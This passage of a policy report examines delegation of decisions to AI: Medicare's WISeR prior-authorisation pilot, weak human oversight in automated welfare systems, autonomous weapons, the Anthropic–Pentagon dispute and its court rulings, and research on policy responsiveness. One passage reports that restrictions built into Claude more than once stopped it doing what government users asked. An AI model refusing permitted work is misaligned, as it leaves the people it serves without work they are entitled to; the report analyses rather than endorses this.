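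The contractor follows the company's decision, so the company has real authority over payment. GAO says the programme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" for certain claims to the companies, as quoted in Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

These companies earn a share of what Medicare saves, whereas the contractors that normally review claims are paid for their costs. CMS audits the companies' decisions and lowers the pay of those with poor quality scores, but only by 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued for the programme's records. For example, a company that receives 10% of savings would earn $1 million by correctly refusing 10,000 requests worth $1,000 each. If it also wrongly refused 2,000 more and nobody appealed, it would earn $1.2 million, or $1.08 million after a 10% penalty. A company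 loses its payment for any refusal overturned on appeal, so with that penalty the extra refusals would stop being profitable once about 44% of them were overturned. CMS can also expel a company for inaccuracy, which may deter it more than the penalty does.

The launch went badly. EFF reports that, according to CMS's records, one request went unanswered for 83 days, although companies are supposed to reply within three. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. EFF opposes much of what it found, but the numbers come from CMS's status reports. Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, erred toward approval, telling CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. Hanson reports that CMS sent warnings to four of the six companies between January and March.

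In the first study of the effects, published in October, Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett used health records from before and after the launch to compare the six states with the rest of the country. University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% relative to other states, and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, so the new requirement probably caused the fall. The drop in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second.

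Neprash and Barnett can't tell whether patients lost care they needed or avoided treatment that wouldn't have helped them. They also compare prior authorisation with no prior authorisation. To isolate the effect of AI, CMS would have to randomly assign similar requests to reviewers with and without AI.

### A signature as a safeguard

WISeR's requirement that a clinician review refusals is a typical government response to worries about automation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and computing scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies. Some forbid decisions made solely by software, some require that officials remain free to disagree with it, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require of them. In the studies he reviews, people defer to wrong recommendations,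 override correct ones, and are poor at telling the two apart.

Green also argues that a policy requiring human review can do harm even if it changes no decisions. It makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and it lets the agency and the supplier blame the official who signed off. Without the promise of review, the agency might have had to show that the system was good enough to use.

Poland had an unusually clear case of oversight in name only. From 2014, job centres used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could receive. Clerks could change the category, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-liberties group, found that they did so in only 0.58% of cases. If clerks would have disagreed with one category in ten after studying every case, then by Aghion and Tirole's formula they judged about 6% of cases themselves.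 The rate alone can't prove inattention, but the clerks had little time, and some feared having to justify a change to a supervisor.

Someone in this position can still take the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The operator of an automated system protects the system and its makers by absorbing responsibility, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light in the control room showed that a valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed, when it was actually stuck open. Although the design of the panel had misled the operators, investigators criticised them heavily.

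A WISeR clinician who signs a refusal after a quick look at an AI summary could be blamed in the same way. Robodebt and the Dutch affair fit Elish's account less well, because the official inquiries mainly blamed ministers, senior officials and, in the Dutch case, judges. In Australia there was often no reviewer to blame. At first, though, both governments made claimants prove that a computer or an official was wrong.

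An agency that hires competent reviewers and gives them time may still not get effective review. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing itself makes people worse at it. Users of AI agents have to approve one step after another, and approval fatigue makes them stop paying attention to what they approve. They also do less of the underlying work, so they lose the skill they would need to spot a mistake, and beginners may never acquire it.

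This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation or from programmers' own accounts. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of skill more directly, in experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of examinations before its introduction and 22% afterwards. They weren't assigned to AI at random, so other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall.

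### Reviewers who did catch errors

Some of the best evidence that officials can notice when software is wrong comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its child-welfare workers answer calls about possible neglect and decide which to investigate, with the help of a statistical score for the family's risk. For a time, a technical fault that nobody had told the workers about caused the software to show wrong scores for some families. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it.

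The Allegheny workers had heard the caller and could look up the family's records, whereas the Dutch officials had a high score with no reasons given for it. The Allegheny workers had also made the same decision without a score before, experience their successors may lack.

In Texas, reviewers under WISeR also seem to have changed many outcomes. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026) cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests there were approved at first, and 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first stage, or 58%, so they did not simply confirm its results. The high rate might also mean that the first stage is set to refer anything doubtful to physicians, or that doctors had sent in missing paperwork in the meantime. The figures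 cover a short period in one state, and CMS hasn't published how often clinicians in the other five states disagree with the AI.

Time and information may not be enough if the reviewer has a reason to agree with the AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno include incentives among the conditions for meaningful review, and WISeR's clinicians work on behalf of companies that earn money from refusals. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important decisions, rotation between tasks, training to recognise fatigue, and regular practice of the underlying work. They also cite evidence that people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own, so a reviewer could record her own view of a sample of files before seeing the AI's answers.

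All of this takes staff time, which an agency that automated because it was short of staff is unlikely to have. Partly for that reason, Green would move the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting a system, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, produce evidence that its form of human review works, and get approval from the public or its representatives. CMS skipped a roughly similar step with WISeR. GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before it took effect, while the health department maintained that the notice was only guidance.

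Green's proposal also has a drawback, because people on a waiting list keep waiting while the agency gathers its evidence. Officials working without software make mistakes too, and the comparison that matters to a claimant is between a decision made with the software and the one she would otherwise get.

### How late the corrections came

Australia ended debts based only on averages 32 months after Carney's ruling. In the Netherlands, the Council of State changed its position 26 months after the ombudsman's report, and parliament took longer to establish what had happened. Poland abolished its profiling in 2019, about a year after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it. In all three countries, complaints alone changed little, and the government gave way after a court or parliament that it didn't control took up the objection.

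This partly supports Kulveit and colleagues. Benefit claimants can't strike, and the agencies didn't need anything from them, so officials could ignore them for years. But courts and elected representatives gave claimants leverage that didn't depend on being useful. None of these systems proved hard to switch off, though governments couldn't reverse the effect on people who had meanwhile lost money, homes or their health. These cases are also a biased sample, because an automated system doesn't cause a scandal if it works well or if nobody has discovered its faults.

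WISeR is still running after eleven months. In April CMS postponed two of the planned treatments. They made up less than 1% of Medicare's spending on the services in the programme, according to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*. Hanson reports that a Republican-led House committee approved a ban on funding the programme in June, but the Senate voted 46–50 along party lines in July against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that funds the government expires on 11 December, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. A House Democratic task force has already recommended ending the programme, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Stopping it would be simple for now, because Medicare's regular contractors still process the claims and most of the treatments it covers needed no advance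 approval a year ago.

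## Delegation in armed forces

Competitive pressure to delegate decisions to AI should be strongest in war. An army that keeps its decisions with people may lose to an opponent whose machines decide faster, whereas a benefits office that does so may run over budget. The people who might object also have less leverage, since soldiers can't resign in the middle of an operation and citizens can't switch to another army.

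The most disputed form of military delegation is the autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated. Armed forces have had limited versions for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself.

### Speed, jamming, numbers and fear

Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres a second and a ship's radar first detects it 24 kilometres away. It will arrive in 80 seconds, so an officer who needs 20 seconds to judge each missile can deal with four. If eight arrive together, she has to let the ship's gun fire automatically or not respond to four of them. The missiles' speed and number are enough to create this pressure to delegate, even if no rival has delegated first.

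A person may also be too slow to stop a mistake. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries, which worked largely automatically, shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen. The crews had the authority to overrule the system but very little time to work out that it was wrong.

In Ukraine, the pressure has come more from jamming. Pilots steer most small attack drones by radio, so each army tries to block the other's signals. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. In early 2025 they estimated that 60–80% of Ukraine's piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets, with jamming among the main causes.

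Engineers responded with software that steers the drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot marks a target on her screen, and the drone flies to it even if the signal drops. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the success rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army needs nearly seven drones per hit on average at a 15% success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. These are field estimates, not results from a controlled trial, but a commander would find even half that improvement hard to turn down.

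The pilot still chooses the target, so this kind of guidance delegates the steering but not the decision to attack. Letting the software choose the target would be a short technical step, because software that can follow a tank can also be set to look for one. Jamming creates demand for drones that work without radio, but these don't have to be autonomous. Both armies have flown drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't block. The cable leaves the pilot in full control, though it adds weight and limits range.

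The number of drones also creates pressure to delegate. Ukraine made about two million in 2024. If every drone needs a pilot, an army with 1,000 pilots can fly only 1,000 drones at once, however many it buys. A pilot who supervises twenty has an average of three seconds a minute for each. AI can also reduce the staff needed at headquarters. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that a US Army corps using Maven, a system that gathers and analyses battlefield data, could use about 20 people for targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq.

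In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, writing in *+972 Magazine*, quoted six Israeli intelligence officers on a system called Lavender, which had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, and that the army knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied this account. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently.

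One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about five working weeks. At ten minutes each, the time the insurer's examiners had at first, the same work would take about three years. If the officers' account is right, they oversaw the decisions in name only, and a 10% error rate would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked.

Unlike the other pressures, fear that an opponent will delegate first depends on what a government believes. President Trump stated in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026) that competitors were deploying autonomous technologies with little regard for human oversight, and ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. The memorandum contains no evidence about what those competitors have deployed. If the competitors have their own reports of American plans, each side may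 be speeding up because of the other, like insurers in the coordination game who delegate only because they expect their rival to.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave a more bureaucratic reason when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. The command is meant to make up for a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

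### What officers think of it

Officers would command AI weapons, answer for their errors and perhaps die if the weapons failed. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and scholar, surveyed officers at two American war colleges, which train future generals and admirals. He asked about hypothetical AI systems, varying whether the system supported battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a person oversaw it. Lushenko reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023 that officers could distrust such systems and still support adopting them. In a 2024 essay for the Modern War Institute, he added that officers trusted AI more if it served non-lethal purposes, worked under close human supervision and spared civilians.

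A prisoner's dilemma could explain why officers support autonomous weapons they distrust. An officer who thinks such a weapon is unreliable may want it anyway if she expects to face one. But she might also support it because it would keep her soldiers out of danger, which is a benefit whatever the enemy does. Researchers following up on Lushenko's work could separate these motives by asking officers whether they would still want the weapon if no opponent had it, much as Bursztyn and colleagues asked students about a campus without TikTok.

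Trainee officers have been warier. Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt surveyed nearly 1,000 of them in Australia, and many were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal systems. But the trainees had little experience of war, and the officers in both countries were responding to hypothetical weapons.

Governments care about officers' views partly because they need officers. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about dependence applies here because an army made up mostly of autonomous weapons would have far fewer people who could refuse an order.

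### What "human judgment" requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it last revised in January 2023. The directive distinguishes weapons by what a person has to do, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

| Type of weapon | What the operator does | Common name |
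|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or a specific group of targets | Human in the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Can watch the weapon and halt an attack | Human on the loop |
| Autonomous | Need do nothing more after activating it | Human out of the loop |

All three have to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and by making sure that its use complies with the law of war, safety rules and her orders. After that, the weapon may choose its own targets. A person doesn't have to approve each shot, although many readers take the phrase to mean this.

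A commander's choice of where to send a weapon can have a large effect on who dies. For example, a weapon might recognise 90% of air-defence vehicles and mistake 1% of civilian lorries for them. If a commander sends it to search an area with five air-defence vehicles and 200 lorries, it will attack an average of 4.5 of the vehicles and two lorries. In a stretch of desert with five air-defence vehicles and only ten lorries, it will still attack an average of 4.5 of the vehicles, but only 0.1 lorries. Choosing the desert prevents 95% of the mistaken attacks, which is probably more than a tired operator would prevent by checking each target on a blurred picture.

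This depends on the commander knowing what is in the area, and on nothing changing after she decides. If a refugee convoy drives in an hour later, her judgement is out of date and nobody may be there to revise it. She has also delegated, as this report uses the term, because the weapon decides which objects to attack. The directive permits that delegation under certain conditions.

One condition in the 2023 version is that three senior officials must review and approve most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. Weapons like Phalanx are exempt because they defend crewed ships or bases, under an operator's supervision, against sudden or massed attacks, which leave people the least time to decide.

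Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, points out that there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons" and argues that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them. A drone that finishes its flight alone after a pilot has marked the target is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definitions, but newspapers often call it autonomous. The same confusion affects polls about autonomous weapons.

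### Anthropic's two bans

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

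According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and couldn't see what the department asked Claude to do. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company had some formal authority over the use of its model but hardly any real authority. The department had raised no security objection to the bans and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the bans were in force.

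In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating a wider deployment, and the department asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with help from Claude. An Anthropic executive then asked a contractor about the model's role, which Pentagon officials took as a sign that the company might interfere in operations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later told them that the company had no objection to what they had done.

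On 9 January Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract. At a meeting on 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept them. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would treat it as a danger to national security and shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act, which would treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the bans.

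Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that today's AI isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours.

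Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the letter, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, saying "we are very close here". The department then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude. Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March.

### One company, two laws

Anthropic had to go to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws, each of which lets the department exclude a supplier that poses a "supply chain risk". The law firm A&O Shearman's guide to the case, *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*, describes the second law as the broader. The table compares the laws and the courts' decisions.

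| | District court, San Francisco, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Section 3252, which originated in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| **Who might pose a risk** | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage or manipulate a product |
| **Why the department acted** | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
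| **Outcome** | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic was not a saboteur under the narrower definition. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public statements, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

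The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result under the 2018 law, which only that court may review. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas held that a supplier can pose a risk without meaning any harm. It is enough that the supplier might manipulate a product so that it doesn't work when the department needs it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition but found that they didn't apply to the broader one.

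So both rulings can stand. The department may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work that contractors do for it. It can't stop those contractors from using Claude in the rest of their business, and civilian agencies may use it. But the courts disagree about the facts, because Lin found that the department acted in response to Anthropic's criticism and the majority in Washington found that it didn't.

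The courts also looked at different parts of the technology. Lin relied on evidence that Anthropic can't reach, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. This is close to what Park calls stacked delegation. Anthropic couldn't enforce the formal authority it had under its contract terms, but it also had influence through training that no contract mentioned. The majority was more worried about that influence.

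Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She reasoned that "manipulate" appears in a list with "sabotage", so it refers to deceptive and subversive acts and does not cover a company openly stating what its product may be used for. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary nearly unlimited power over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not yet decided on the request on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. The full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

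### How much one supplier's refusal changed

If selection works among AI suppliers as it does among the insurers, a supplier that limits how its AI is used should lose its place to suppliers that don't. Anthropic lost its place within a day. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon changed its mind, but the department could still buy AI for any lawful use from other suppliers.

The pressure came from the government as well as from rival suppliers. Losing the contract alone would have cost Anthropic up to $200 million. The company says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times as much. In the two insurers' market, customers gradually move to the cheaper policy, but here a single customer set out to make refusal expensive. It could do so because it is a government, so the case provides little evidence of how fast an ordinary market removes a supplier that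 refuses on principle.

If all four suppliers had kept the same two bans, the department would have had to accept them or go without the best American models. Even a united refusal might have failed, since Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act and the department can also adapt open-source models or build its own. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI signed even though at least some of its employees objected.

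The replacement also had some limits. According to OpenAI's published account, its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract language it released allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each target, so this clause may add little to the Pentagon's existing restrictions. The limit might also loosen if the department relaxed its policy.

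Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", though he had an obvious interest in criticising a competitor. OpenAI replied that its protections didn't rest on contract wording alone, because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared employees involved. A model in a distant data centre can't steer a drone that has lost its signal, so the cloud restriction does rule out the use that jamming creates the most demand for. It wouldn't prevent the same model from choosing targets for an officer at headquarters who has 20 seconds to approve each one.

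Anthropic's bans applied regardless of the Pentagon's policy, but the company couldn't check whether the Pentagon obeyed them. OpenAI may be able to check more, though it promised less. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement would have prevented more delegation, because the full contracts and the uses of the models are secret.

The department's need for Anthropic also gave the company some leverage. According to news reports that Lin cites, senior White House officials met Amodei in April, while the lawsuits were under way, to discuss Mythos, a new Anthropic model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the National Security Agency began using it. In line with Kulveit and colleagues' theory, the government found it harder to shut out a supplier of something it couldn't easily get elsewhere. Anthropic would lose that leverage once another supplier caught up.

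It is also unclear whether the dispute changed any weapon. In April, the Congressional Research Service noted that the Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Claude or any other leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. The drones in Ukraine rely on small, specialised programs that fit on a cheap chip and that many companies can write. Even if one maker of language models fully enforced a ban, armies could still delegate the choice of targets to other software.

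### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's first argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Hegseth accused the company of seeking veto power over military operations, and wrote that the president and the American people should decide, "not unelected tech executives". A missile maker doesn't normally choose what the buyer may fire its missiles at. If every AI supplier wrote its own rules, soldiers would have to remember which orders each model would refuse.

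Officials also worried that getting Anthropic's permission would take too long. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, in a December 2025 meeting, that the department phone the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. A crew defending a ship against missiles that arrive in 80 seconds would not have time to call. The majority in Washington took such worries seriously, and noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

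Much of this argument is undisputed. Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier, and Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its vendor. A company that declines to sell something has no veto if the buyer can go elsewhere. The parties disagreed over whether the government could also punish the refusal.

The democratic argument would be stronger if Congress had set the limits. "Any lawful use" restricts little because few laws apply. No US statute prohibits letting a weapon choose its own targets, and Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the department can rewrite. Congress has required the Secretary to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to submit an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons until 2029, but neither duty restricts what the armed forces may do. In practice, "elected government" means the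 president and the people he appoints. His election does not show that voters share his view on this subject, since large majorities in polls want a person to make the final decision on lethal force.

Anthropic also gave different reasons for its two bans. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, like a manufacturer's warning about how much weight a crane can lift. A manufacturer knows things about its product that the buyer doesn't, and it might withdraw the warning once the product improves. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance partly because AI makes possible things that existing law wasn't written to address. That may well be true, but legislators normally decide what to do about outdated law, so the Pentagon's argument is stronger on surveillance.

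### The June memorandum

While the cases were in court, Trump turned the department's position into general policy. The memorandum of 5 June requires national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, though agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets this as an order to drop companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

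If that reading is right, suppliers no longer have to guess what happened to Anthropic and why, because the purchasing rules themselves now favour companies that set no limits. The memorandum does require AI systems to be reliable and controllable, keeps commanders accountable for their use, and bars agencies from using AI for unlawful surveillance. Its passages on rights mostly restate duties that agencies already had, and *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses them as "lip service".

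The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required him to review it every year after that. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force. An update could loosen the review of new weapons, or it could just clarify the definitions, as Tan recommends. Either would be compatible with the memorandum's call for "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command.

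### The defence bill and nuclear weapons

Congress may decide part of this matter itself instead of leaving it to the Secretary. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets policy for the armed forces. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft's provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, which came largely from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted them.

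The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the requirement in more detail. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene and stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would collect reports of failures and near misses. A Secretary could no longer remove these requirements by issuing a new directive.

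The requirement for records may prove the most useful. In the insurance example, an auditor couldn't tell a careful examiner from a careless one by counting how often they overruled the system. Investigators could check whether a weapon's operator had any real chance to step in if they had a log of what the weapon detected, when she saw it and how long she took to respond.

These conditions would not slow delegation much if the armed forces met them. The same draft urges the department to "maximize uses" of these technologies, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary says the bill would permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. The bill would also have a testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. With that cut, the office would be short of time and staff, like many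 of the reviewers whose failings it is supposed to guard against.

The draft would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. People who argue for keeping a person in that decision often cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. He was right, as the system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

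Petrov had a reason to doubt the warning that didn't come from the system itself. A president with only a few minutes to respond may have no such reason if AI has assembled all the evidence he sees. He would keep the formal authority that the bill protects, but his decision would depend largely on the system that produced the warning. The ban wouldn't prevent this, and it doesn't cover using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to prohibit in a separate bill.

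The ban also gives up a possible advantage. By Schelling's reasoning, a country could deter an attack by making its retaliation automatic, so that an enemy would have nothing to gain from killing its leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for roughly this purpose, though by most accounts a crew in a bunker still had to act before any missile flew. It also kept the system secret, and a threat can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The United States has missile submarines that can survive a first strike and retaliate under human command, so it has less to gain from automation than a country whose weapons an enemy could destroy on the ground.

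As far as the public record shows, the provisions aren't yet law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's version had not gone beyond committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong safeguards. Presidents signed the last three annual defence bills in the second half of December, after negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on a common text. Those negotiators can drop a provision that only one chamber wants.

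## Whether votes and laws hold institutions back

In polls, large majorities favour human control of lethal force, but the negotiators who settle the defence bill can drop its rules on human judgment without most voters noticing. Political scientists use the term "policy responsiveness" for how closely policy follows public opinion, and they disagree about how strong it is in the United States. Their disagreement matters for AI because many people who want human control pay little attention to the subject.

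### Whose opinion predicts policy

The best-known study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular policy change. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among the affluent, meaning those at the 90th percentile of income. They also worked out which side 43 prominent interest groups took, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

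Taken alone, middle-income support predicted policy fairly well. Its coefficient, which measures how strongly support goes with adoption, was 0.64, compared with 0.81 for the affluent. When Gilens and Page put both income groups and the interest groups into one model, the coefficients were 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for the interest groups, but only 0.03 for the middle-income group. They concluded that average citizens have little or no influence of their own and get what they want mainly when richer people want it too.

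The two income groups want nearly the same things (their support for the 1,779 proposals has a correlation of 0.94), so very few cases can show whose wishes count. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which middle-income people had real influence, with a coefficient of about 0.4. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method still estimated their influence as close to zero.

A simple count shows a less dramatic difference than the model does. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the affluent and the middle were on the same side of 89.6% of the proposals. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did better at getting new policies adopted. The government made 37% of the changes that only a majority of the affluent wanted, but 26% of those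 that only a majority of the middle wanted.

In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), Enns argued that policy would end up in about the same place even if officials listened only to middle-income people, because they and the affluent tend to rank proposals in the same order. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that such coincidental agreement is not enough for democracy. This matters for human control because a majority that depends on the affluent agreeing with it loses its protection if the affluent change their minds, for example because they own shares in companies that save money with AI.

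Gilens also used a second method, which looked only at proposals that one income group supported by at least ten percentage points more than another. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows how this can make poorer people look powerless when they aren't. The affluent liked some of these proposals better, and the poor liked the others better. Within each group of proposals, the chance of adoption can rise with support among the poor. But the proposals that the affluent liked better passed more often overall, and support for them among the poor was lower because of how the groups are defined. When the groups are combined, the two patterns cancel out and the poor seem to have no effect, which is an example of Simpson's paradox.

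Enns concludes that the data can't separate the income groups, and instead compares the whole public with organised interests. In his model, going from the lowest to the highest public support in the data multiplies the odds of adoption by about 22. The same move in business groups' support multiplies them by about 11, but the difference could be due to chance.

None of this rules out domination by the very rich. Enns points out that a family at the 90th percentile earned about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together. Surveys of such families don't measure the influence of billionaires or AI companies, and the data end in 2002.

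Both sides of the dispute agree that popular proposals often fail. By Bashir's count, when at least 80% of middle-income people favoured a change, the government made it within four years only 47% of the time. When neither income group favoured a change, it happened about half as often, 23% of the time.

This inertia works against human control. An insurer usually needs no new law to let AI decide its claims, so people who object have to get policy changed to stop it.

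### A majority that isn't watching

*Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010) offers a different explanation of who wins. Its main finding is that business has less power over an issue the more the public cares about it. The chapter concludes a book about company takeover rules in Europe and Japan, which matter greatly to managers but hold little interest for most voters.

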